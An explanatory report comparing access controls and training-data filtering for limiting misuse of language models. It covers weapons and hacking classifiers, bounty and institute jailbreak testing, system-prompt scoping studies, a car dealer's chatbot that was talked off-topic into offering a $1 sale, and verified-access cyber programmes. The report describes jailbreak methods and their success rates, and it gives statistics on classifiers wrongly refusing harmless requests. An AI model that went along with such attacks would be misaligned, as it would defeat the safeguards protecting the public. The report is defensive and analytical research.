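# Limiting misuse of language models by controlling access or by limiting training data

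## The two approaches and how to judge them

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text to produce text in response to what a user types. Much of what it learns is dual use, meaning it is useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. A model that can explain how a virus enters a cell may help both a vaccine researcher and someone who wants to start an outbreak. A model that finds flaws in software helps people who repair them and people who use them to break in.

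A developer who worries about misuse of a language model can control access to it or limit its training data. With access control, whoever runs the model limits who may use it, or what users may ask it and receive from it. The model's abilities stay intact. Developers can instead limit the training data so that the model does not acquire dangerous knowledge or skills. This leaves fewer dangerous abilities to restrict, but it makes them unavailable to everyone, including vaccine researchers. Developers can also combine the two approaches.

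### How a language model gets its abilities

A language model is a network of simple processing units. The strengths of the connections between them are numbers called weights or parameters, and training adjusts those numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into stages. Developers first collect text, clean it and remove duplicates. Then, in pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm corrects the weights. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model its broad knowledge. Post-training covers the later stages that shape behaviour and skills. Much of it is fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data. Developers use it, for example, to teach a model to hold a conversation or to turn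 down certain requests.

After training, a model can get more information through its prompt, which may contain a question, a pasted article, or pages added by a search tool. This is in-context information, as opposed to what the model learned in training. Companies also add other software around the model, such as filters that check incoming prompts and outgoing answers.

Each limit acts at a different point along this path. Data filtering, which mostly happens before pretraining, removes material on a chosen subject from the training data so that the model does not learn it. Refusal training happens in post-training. Identity checks and filters on prompts and answers come last, while the model is in use. The order matters because later steps can undo earlier ones. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) that data filtering can fail if someone supplies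 the missing knowledge during use or through fine-tuning.

Refusal training is hard to classify. Like access control, it limits what users may ask, but it is part of the model's weights, so anyone with a copy of them can train it away.

### Four forms of limit

Access control and limited data each come in two forms.

| Form | What it restricts | When it acts | What the model still knows |
|---|---|---|---|
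| Limit on users | Who may use the model | At sign-up or log-in | Everything it learned |
| Limit on requests | What users may ask and receive | At each prompt and answer | Everything it learned |
| Data filtering | One subject within a general corpus | Before or during training | Everything except, ideally, that subject |
| Specialised model | The corpus as a whole, which comes mainly from one field | In all of training or its last stages | The field, plus whatever an underlying general model had already learned |

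To limit users, an operator needs a way to tell them apart, and may ask for identification, an employer's name or a stated purpose. Verified-access programmes, for example, give vetted security specialists help with hacking that the public cannot get. To limit requests, the operator sorts the text instead, often with a classifier, a smaller model that labels text. Classifiers make mistakes in both directions. A false positive is harmless text wrongly flagged, such as a nurse's question about the symptoms of a poison. A jailbreak is the opposite failure, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition that found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems.

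Developers can limit training data in two ways, which people often confuse because both involve choosing what goes into the corpus. Data filtering removes one subject from a general corpus. The subject the model should not learn is the forget domain, and the subjects it should still know make up the retain domain. Developers often use classifiers for this sorting too, and a false positive is then a harmless document that the model never learns from. The other way is to train a specialised model, wholly or in its last stages, on data from one field so that it can do that field's tasks. The developer instead selects material for its usefulness, and the model's ignorance of other subjects is a by-product.

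A specialised model trained from scratch on only financial text will contain little information about pathogens, but nobody intended this and probably nobody checked. If the developer instead fine-tuned a general model on financial text, most of the general model's knowledge probably remains. Specialising a model in a dual-use field such as biology may well raise the risk of misuse.

### Where the choice came from

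On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a smaller version with 124 million. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing among the malicious uses the company could foresee. In May, OpenAI published a version with 355 million parameters and called its policy "staged release", meaning the gradual release of a family of models, with time after each step to study the effects. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of the company's earlier stance. OpenAI released a version with 774 million parameters in August and the full model in November.

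The delay lasted nine months but did little to keep GPT-2 exclusive, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that fine-tuned versions could write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. The lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because nobody can monitor what happens on other people's computers, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Withholding the larger versions was also a crude way to limit misuse, because the smaller ones wrote worse about everything, harmful or not.

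OpenAI changed its method with GPT-3 in June 2020. It kept the weights private and offered access through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the API would bring in revenue, such large models were too expensive for most users to run, and the company could respond to misuse after launch. The arrangement used both forms of access control. OpenAI admitted only customers it had approved, and each application had to pass a review of how open-ended it was, how risky it was, and who its end users would be. Topic limits and content filters could count in an application's favour. In current terms, GPT-2 ended up as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter, while GPT-3 was closed-weight, meaning it ran only on servers that its developer controlled or approved.

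In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, turned this practice into a general argument. He defined structured access as a controlled, arm's-length interaction between a user and an AI system. It requires controls on how people use the system, as well as controls that stop them from modifying or copying it to escape those limits. The argument distinguishes sharing a model as information from providing it as a tool. A developer who shares a model as information can only decide how much to disclose, and Shevlane argues that no amount is right, because users know either too little to run the model or enough to do anything with it. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot they published without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate text with it unless they found substitute code online, and then they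 could use it without restriction. A developer who provides the model as a tool can set rules, watch for violations and change the rules later.

Shevlane also compared the two approaches using the example of a developer who does not want a language model used for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, or could vet users and turn away anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis. Shevlane preferred vetting. Another example is a chatbot built on GPT-3 that limits which requests it answers. Its hidden prompt contains a few sample questions, with answers to the mathematical ones and a polite refusal of the political one, in the hope that the model will follow the pattern. The model still retains the political information it learned in training.

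Both approaches have since appeared in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The European Commission describes the code in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists example mitigations that include "filtering and cleaning training data", filtering inputs and outputs, and "staging the access to the model", such as by limiting API access to vetted users. The item on training data gives only weak support for limiting data to prevent misuse, because it does not mention dangerous knowledge. Its one example is data that might give a model bad tendencies, such as reasoning traces that misrepresent how a model reached its answer. Signatories need not adopt any particular item, but they must choose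 mitigations that suit how they release the model and that hold up well enough against jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning.

### Three yardsticks

Limits as different as checking users' identities and leaving some virology out of the training data can be compared by how reliably each one works, how much misuse remains possible, and what capability legitimate users lose.

Reliability is how well a limit holds against people who know about it and want to get past it. For access control, testers can count the jailbreaks that work or the false identities that pass. Limited data is harder to test because they have to show that the model lacks an ability. Asking a model for real help with a weapon is hazardous, so researchers often use a proxy test, which measures harmless knowledge as a stand-in for a dangerous ability. A low score is decent evidence that the model lacks textbook knowledge, but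 weaker evidence about what a determined person could do with its help. Uplift studies measure this more directly by comparing people who have an AI system with people who do not, but they need human participants. Testers of limited data also need to measure tamper resistance, which is how much further training it takes to restore an ability that the developer removed or suppressed.

Remaining exposure depends on who can still get harmful help, and how much money, skill and time they need to get it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) distinguish four kinds of actor in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on modest hardware. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build other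 software around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power on the scale of a developer's own. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and post the result, after which an ordinary user only has to download it.

Exposure also depends on what else is available. Bengio and colleagues describe marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by existing models and other technologies. A filter therefore provides very little protection if it blocks information that people can find with any search engine.

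Access control deprives some legitimate users of a model's capabilities, such as a nurse whose question is flagged, a researcher who cannot pass the vetting, or a hospital that may not send patient data to another company's servers. An operator can often correct such mistakes quickly by adjusting a classifier or approving a customer. A gap in the training data is harder to repair, and it affects trusted experts as much as anyone. Specialised models give up breadth and sometimes perform worse even in their own domain. OpenAI found in 2019 that GPT-2 was better at modelling Wikipedia, news and books than models trained on those sources alone, though it fell short of specialised systems at tasks such as translation and summarisation.

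Access control also has a political drawback. Shevlane considers the objection that it concentrates power in developers, who decide what everyone else may do and have a commercial interest in the decision. The reply is that publishing a model gives each person the freedom to use it but no say over how others do. To spread that power, governments or independent bodies would have to set the rules of access. But this reply describes how the rules ought to be set, so the objection still holds where companies set them alone.

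### Why public weights change the answer

Identity checks, filters and monitoring all depend on the developer's control of the interface between user and model, as Tse and colleagues point out. A person who has downloaded the weights can run the model without these safeguards, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. A small number of harmful training examples can also undo the safety training that makes a model refuse requests. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods for making a trained model "unlearn" a subject.

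Data filtering, by contrast, still limits what a model can do after others obtain its weights. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times more effective against hostile fine-tuning than defences that developers add afterwards. Tse and colleagues explain that a user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned. A user can still teach the model that capability or supply the missing material in context. Filtering therefore makes an attacker do more work, and the experiments on weapons-related biology try to measure how much. The two sources differ slightly on whether filtering affects legitimate uses. Tse and colleagues cite studies that found no loss on unrelated tasks, while Bengio and colleagues caution that filtering may harm beneficial abilities. Both can be true, since filtering could weaken a model in subjects close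 to the filtered one without affecting unrelated tasks.

Keeping weights closed makes access control workable but doesn't prevent all misuse. Thieves could copy the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Some companies let customers fine-tune models on the company's servers, which can also override safeguards. A developer may also release weights it first kept closed, as Z.AI did in 2026 with GLM-5.3. The model went first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group and an API, and became downloadable only after safety evaluations. Once it was downloadable, vetting no longer limited who could use it.

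A rival can also make a restricted skill public by releasing an open-weight model that has it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones. A company that puts a dangerous skill behind an identity check may therefore keep it from the public for only a matter of months, unless the developers of open-weight models leave that skill out of theirs.

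## Limiting what users may ask: weapons filters on Claude and a car dealer's chatbot

Developers who keep a model on their own servers can limit requests by allowing every subject except a short list of dangerous ones, or by allowing one subject and refusing the rest. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the first approach to block help with weapons of mass destruction. A business that puts a chatbot on its website usually wants the second. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should discuss only cars.

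If the people who write the rules overlook a dangerous subject, a weapons filter lets requests about it through, while a car dealer's chatbot refuses them because they have nothing to do with cars. But the chatbot's restriction only works if the system can recognise off-topic requests of every kind, and many general-purpose models are bad at this.

### How Anthropic's weapons filter works

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter is based on a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that lists what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The allowed categories include common medications, the properties of household chemicals and high-school chemistry.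 The researchers found the allowed list essential because without it the filter blocked too many harmless questions.

The classifiers learn from synthetic examples written to fit the rules. To write them, Anthropic used a model that it had trained to be helpful but not to refuse. The model wrote questions in every category and answered them, and another model discarded any accidental refusals. The researchers made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by adding known jailbreaks, and they had a model invent further attacks. They also added harmless text from outside contractors. To cover a new danger, the company can edit the rules and generate new examples.

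One classifier then checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless conversations.

### The first version under attack

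Sharma and colleagues worried mainly about universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. A trick that works on one question is of limited use to an untrained person who wants to make a weapon, because that person needs correct help with many steps and cannot tell when an answer is wrong.

Anthropic ran a bounty programme to look for universal jailbreaks. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 of them actively took part. The company explained the system's design to participants and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about weapons. An automated grader compared each answer with what a model without safeguards would write, and counted it as a success if its score for relevant detail was at least half as high.

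The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (margin of error 3,242 to 7,417 hours) and filed 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions, and nine reports contained answers to more than six. When the researchers counted only answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report had more than five, and the most successful tester had six across all of their reports. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a software error that briefly kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it.

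This was a strong result, but the prototype was useless as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

Sharma and colleagues also used a simple model to explain why partial protection matters. Suppose making a weapon takes N steps, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, as the best tester did. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all of them is 0.6^N, which is about 0.6% for ten steps. They offered this only as an illustration, and assuming independence makes the defence look stronger than it is. A jailbreak that works on one question may well work on similar ones, and attackers can try again after a failure.

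On a sample of the testers' prompts, attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with ordinary refusal training. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The rates without classifiers are low, probably because testers had often changed the meaning of a question while trying to get it past the filter.

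The researchers then built a version that needed less computing and covered only chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts that had been kept out of its training, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Another version, which used the same improved method to cover the full range of weapons, wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. The bounty hunters had not attacked either version, so these practical systems had been tested much less than the earlier one, which was impractical.

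### A cheaper successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first attacked the earlier design. Its main weakness was that the output classifier checked the model's answer without the user's question. Testers found four universal jailbreaks, in an average of 27 hours each. Attacks on this design can also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of hard science questions, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Attackers who get through may therefore get poor help, though the gap between the two scores suggests that a better attack could reduce the model's capability less.

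The researchers made three changes. First, they used an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the question but increased computation by half. They then put a small classifier that needs little computation in front of it to screen everything and pass on only the suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because it doesn't block anything itself.

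The last change made use of numbers that the model computes anyway. As it writes, a language model produces a long list of internal values, h, for each token. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that turns these values into a probability of harm:

p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w and b are numbers that the probe learns in training, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe and the classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the classifier. The system then takes a weighted average of the two scores.

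Bounty hunters attacked all four systems, this time with eight questions. An attack counted as a "serious weakness" if it got answers to more than five of them, and as a universal jailbreak if it got answers to all eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Universal jailbreaks found | Traffic refused |
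|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe (final) | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is that the final system needs less computation. If the first-generation system added roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the final one adds less than 1%.

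The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker. Testers spent 1,736 hours on it and found one serious weakness, after 30 hours. At the first generation's rate, they would be expected to find between three and four in the same number of attempts, and would find one or none by chance about one time in nine. The difference between the final system and the two-stage system without a probe could easily be due to chance. The zeros in the table also depend on who did the testing. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

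Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.05% for their system and 0.073% for a first-generation system, a like-for-like drop of about a third. They also compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, which makes the improvement look nearly eightfold. The discrepancy may come partly from the unit of measurement, since Sharma and colleagues reported a share of conversations and Cunningham and colleagues a share of queries.

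### A million harmless requests

If a service received one million harmless requests a day, the 2025 prototype would block 440,000 of them, or 44%. The improved method would block 17,400 if it covered all the weapon types and 3,800 if it covered only chemical weapons. The final 2026 system would block 500. These are slight overestimates, because the published rates for real traffic may include a few requests that should have been blocked.

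Wrongly blocking 500 requests in a million each day is a low error rate, but nearly everyone the filter stops is still innocent. If 50 people a day asked for help with a weapon and the filter caught all of them, 500 of the 550 blocked requests would be harmless.

The errors also affect some users more than others. A toxicologist might run into the filter every week, while a novelist would probably never notice it. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If 1% of the service's traffic concerned chemistry and biology, and all 500 errors occurred there, the filter would block 5% of those questions.

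Hacking requests are harder to filter than weapons requests because many hacking skills also have legitimate uses. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for dangerous hacking requests, and later published a list of what they are and are not meant to block. Debugging, patching and malware analysis count as harmless. But SecurityBrief UK reported that the classifiers have a wider "safety margin" than those on earlier models, so they sometimes block harmless requests that they cannot clearly identify as safe. Operators can ease this problem by reducing the filters for vetted users.

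### How long the safeguards hold

Anthropic ran the tests above itself. The best independent evidence comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models for their developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the second model for certain malicious requests, which the UK government summarised as a rise from minutes to several hours. The institute has still found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

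The protection is also narrow. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the institute took about five hours to get help with biological misuse but ten minutes to get other kinds of harmful content. Davies, who works at the institute, attributes the improvement to developers' investment in safeguards. Differences in capability account for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks, so more capable models are not much safer by default.

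In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The institute later took six hours to develop one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reported that the institute also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch of the next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI blocked those specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

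A jailbreak can also cause legitimate users to lose access. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government restricted it because of a hacking jailbreak, and users around the world did not get it back until 1 July, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

Some claimed jailbreaks don't get past the classifiers. When one researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that its strongest protections run separately from the model, so they still work when someone gets past the model's own refusals. The company told SecurityWeek that some of the published outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

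Fewer of the previously known jailbreaks work on newer Claude models. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that 130 still worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because the June suspension cut the testing short, and the counts are not specific to weapons.

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimated the cost of this kind of attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the nonprofit's researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, built software that recombined them automatically, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this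 way would cost more than $14,000. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives costs of about $58 and $278 for the two weaker models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

FAR.AI could not break GPT-5.6, although the AI Security Institute had done so in every round. OpenAI had fixed the reported attacks by then, and the two groups also modelled different kinds of attacker. FAR.AI tested what someone could do with little effort and known techniques, and its researchers warn that an expert, like those at the institute, would find many more ways in. The best filters now seem to stop most ordinary users who copy a jailbreak from a forum, while a skilled team can still get through in hours or days. That team also has to keep its method secret from the developer, who can fix a closed-weight model once the method is known. An attacker who only wants an answer can instead use the model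 with the weakest safeguards, as long as it is capable enough to provide one.

### A chatbot for selling cars

In December 2023, Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealer, had a chatbot on its website that ran on OpenAI's technology. Chris White, a programmer, noticed the words "powered by ChatGPT" and wanted to see how general it was. According to Futurism, White told Business Insider that he asked "the most non-Chevy-of-Watsonville question I could think of", a request for a computer program, and the chatbot wrote one. Screenshots spread, and other people joined in. The Autopian described one conversation in which the chatbot wrote code for the equations of fluid flow and another in which it appeared to recommend a Ford truck. Someone else got it to explain the Communist Manifesto. In the best-known exchange, it agreed to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar and called this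 a legally binding offer.

Fullpath, which supplied the chatbot, saw things differently. In *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, Horwitz (2023), the company's chief executive, pointed to the thousands of chats its product handled every day. Gizmodo reported that Horwitz also said people had been "at it for hours", that many of their attempts had failed, and that the chatbot had never disclosed confidential information about the dealership. This may all be true, but White's request was unsophisticated.

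The harm was small, since the dealer only paid for strangers' computing and suffered some embarrassment. But the case shows that a general model's safety training does little to enforce this kind of limit. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and to help with nearly everything else, including harmless requests to write computer programs.

### Why a system prompt is a weak limit

The usual way to confine a general model to one job is a system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator places ahead of the conversation. It is inexpensive and takes minutes to change. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues explain in *Scoping LLMs* that it is also fragile, because the instructions only add text to the model's input and don't change the model itself. The user's messages are part of the same input, and any part of it can influence the answer strongly enough to override what came before.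 Developers now train models to give priority to the operator's instructions, which helps, but the limit still depends on how the model interprets them.

Delcourt and colleagues want operators to adopt "default deny", a computer security principle under which a system blocks everything not explicitly allowed. They argue that people will never agree on a full list of bad uses, but an organisation knows what its own chatbot is for. Training a model for one field takes more work, and they expect it to perform worse than a restricted general model.

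In their own small experiments, they tried to make two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, answer multiple-choice questions about science and mathematics and refuse all others. System prompts either changed very little or made the models worse at everything. A classifier that used the model's internal values, much like Anthropic's probe, worked far better, cutting accuracy on forbidden subjects to 5% or less. But it also reduced the smaller model's performance on permitted questions by 18% and the larger model's by 6.5%. The models had originally scored only 33% and 48% on those questions, where guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the results are weak evidence about the models businesses use.

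Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, ran a broader comparison at IBM. In one test they allowed a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral to do six kinds of language task, such as summarising news and judging whether a film review was positive, and trained it to refuse mathematics and the step-by-step execution of programs. They then tested it on kinds of off-topic request that were not in its training, such as a request for a recipe.

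They compared a system prompt alone with four other methods, each combined with that prompt. Fine-tuning trained the model on examples of good answers and refusals. Preference training showed it pairs of responses and taught it to favour the right one. "Circuit breakers" trained the model to keep its internal values the same for permitted requests but change them completely for forbidden ones, which stops it from answering the forbidden ones usefully. The last method was a probe.

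| Method | Permitted requests refused | Off-topic requests refused (kinds used in training) | Off-topic requests refused (new kinds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

The last column matters most, because no operator can anticipate everything that people will ask. Fine-tuning made the model better at its job, and the model almost never refused a permitted request, but it mostly learned to refuse the particular requests it had seen in training. Training on more varied examples improved this. The probe recognised unfamiliar requests best, but it also refused almost a fifth of the permitted ones. It did much better when Yunis and colleagues changed the job to mathematics and programming, refusing 93% of new kinds of request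 and only 4% of permitted ones. Circuit breakers resisted deliberate attacks best, but they were hard to tune, and small changes in the training could ruin the result.

Even 4% is 80 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's final weapons filter. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Anthropic had far more resources and a much narrower target. Still, an operator who used this probe for a chatbot that gets 10,000 permitted questions a day would refuse 400 of them.

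### Requests in disguise

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether system prompts alone could keep models to 21 jobs, including bank helper and medical scheduling assistant. Each assistant received 50 questions it should answer and 3,351 factual exam questions it should refuse, in English, Chinese and Hindi. The researchers also used a language model to disguise each exam question as a request that fit the assistant's job.

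Their score balances helpfulness against refusal. If A is the percentage of permitted questions that the assistant accepts, and R is the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised off-topic questions, then the score is 2AR / (A + R). An assistant that answers everything gets zero, and so does one that refuses everything. These are some of the results in English:

| Model | Permitted questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused | Score |
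|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81% | 95.14% | 95.24% | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76% | 99.90% | 99.19% | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05% | 98.38% | 63.35% | 89.04 |
| Mistral (24 billion parameters) | 73.14% | 99.91% | 76.44% | 79.96 |
| Qwen-3 (235 billion) | 99.05% | 99.32% | 28.70% | 77.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90% | 7.90% | 77.96% | 60.05 |
| Llama-3.3 (70 billion) | 99.62% | 69.73% | 4.21% | 53.93 |

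Lei and colleagues conclude that all the models they evaluated are highly unsafe in this sense, which is fair for most of the 20 open-weight models but too harsh for the two at the top of the table. A system prompt worked much better as a limit on the best closed models of 2025 than on the cheaper models a small business might choose. But high scores don't guarantee that a model will stick to its assigned job, since the researchers also found an attack that made GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 answer an unrelated programming question.

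After Llama-3.3, acting as a human-resources assistant, answered one disguised off-topic question, its refusal rate fell from 99.60% to 52.99% for plain off-topic questions and from 68.92% to 2.79% for disguised ones.

Lei and colleagues suspected that a model loses track of the system prompt because the user's message comes later, just before the answer. They added a short reminder after each message telling the model to go back to its instructions. With the reminder, Llama-3.3 refused 85.43% of disguised questions instead of 4.21%, and still accepted 98.29% of permitted ones. But the same reminder made other models refuse many more permitted questions. The share accepted by Google's Gemma-3, with 27 billion parameters, fell from 73.71% to 37.14%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 96.67% to 56.57%. The Mistral model improved in English, but in Hindi it accepted fewer than one permitted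 question in five.

In a gentler remedy, the model was told to restate the user's question in its simplest form before responding. This raised GPT-5's refusal of disguised questions from 63.35% to 74.52% and reduced the share of permitted questions it accepted by less than one percentage point. Llama-3.3 improved less with this remedy than with the reminder, and Gemma-3 got worse overall. Both remedies need no training and cost almost nothing to run, but an operator would have to test them on the particular model and in every language its customers use.

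How well a one-subject limit prevents misuse depends on the subject. A dealer's chatbot that actually kept to cars would refuse questions about nerve agents even if nobody had listed them as forbidden. A university's chemistry tutor could not exclude them so easily, because the course covers much of the relevant knowledge. Its operator would need a filter like Anthropic's for questions within chemistry, where students and attackers may ask nearly the same things.

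## Limiting who may use a model: verified access to AI with hacking skills

Hacking poses the same problem as the chemistry course. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and explain how they did it, and some organisations employ a "red team" to imitate real attackers. Both look for vulnerabilities (flaws an intruder could use) and write exploits (programs that use those flaws). Criminals do the same work without permission. A filter based only on a request's text cannot distinguish authorised testers from criminals, so in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to check who was asking.

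### Glasswing and the first vetted users

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations that secure critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). More than 33,000 of these ranked as critical or high severity. The total comes from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic expects the real impact to be at least five times higher.

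Repairs have been much slower. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, examined a different set, the flaws in Anthropic's public disclosure record. Of the 26,153 findings that Anthropic reported, 2,736 had reached the record, and 202 were listed there as fixed, about 7% of the flaws on the record and less than 1% of all the findings. Restricting Mythos gave defenders a head start, but these figures suggest they had used little of it. Attackers had also been slow. In September, Garrity found that they had exploited only two of 300 vulnerabilities that Anthropic or its partners had discovered.

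Anthropic also put limits on the models it did release. Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April with classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests. In the launch announcement, quoted by AppSec Santa (2026), Anthropic said it hoped to learn enough from these blocks to release models like Mythos broadly one day. Security professionals could apply to the original Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the classifiers on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models.

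OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, began with three levels of access, according to C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils "Daybreak"*. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders could use the same model with safeguards adjusted for their work, through Trusted Access for Cyber. Authorised red teams and penetration testers could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version. In June, OpenAI also began letting approved security companies use the middle level in products and services for their customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

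### The government's restrictions in June

Until June 2026, the companies decided for themselves who could use these models. On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the government to vet the most advanced AI systems for up to 30 days before release. Officials had not yet worked out the details when Anthropic launched two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a week later. Fable was for the public, and Anthropic presented it as a safer version of Mythos.

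Three days after the launch, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all use of both models by foreign nationals. To be sure of complying, the company blocked both models for every customer, as The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of 'dangerous' Anthropic ban* (2026) reported. An operator that can't reliably tell its customers' nationalities can obey such an order only by blocking everyone.

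Officials had worried about these abilities since Anthropic warned that malicious hackers might exploit Mythos's ability to find flaws. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, said on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive had told Washington "he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks thought there was some truth in the alarm. More immediately, Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud supplier, had found a jailbreak that got Fable to write "proofs of concept", according to people who spoke to Axios for *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). These are small programs that show a flaw is real. Security teams use them to understand and fix flaws, but attackers can learn from them too.

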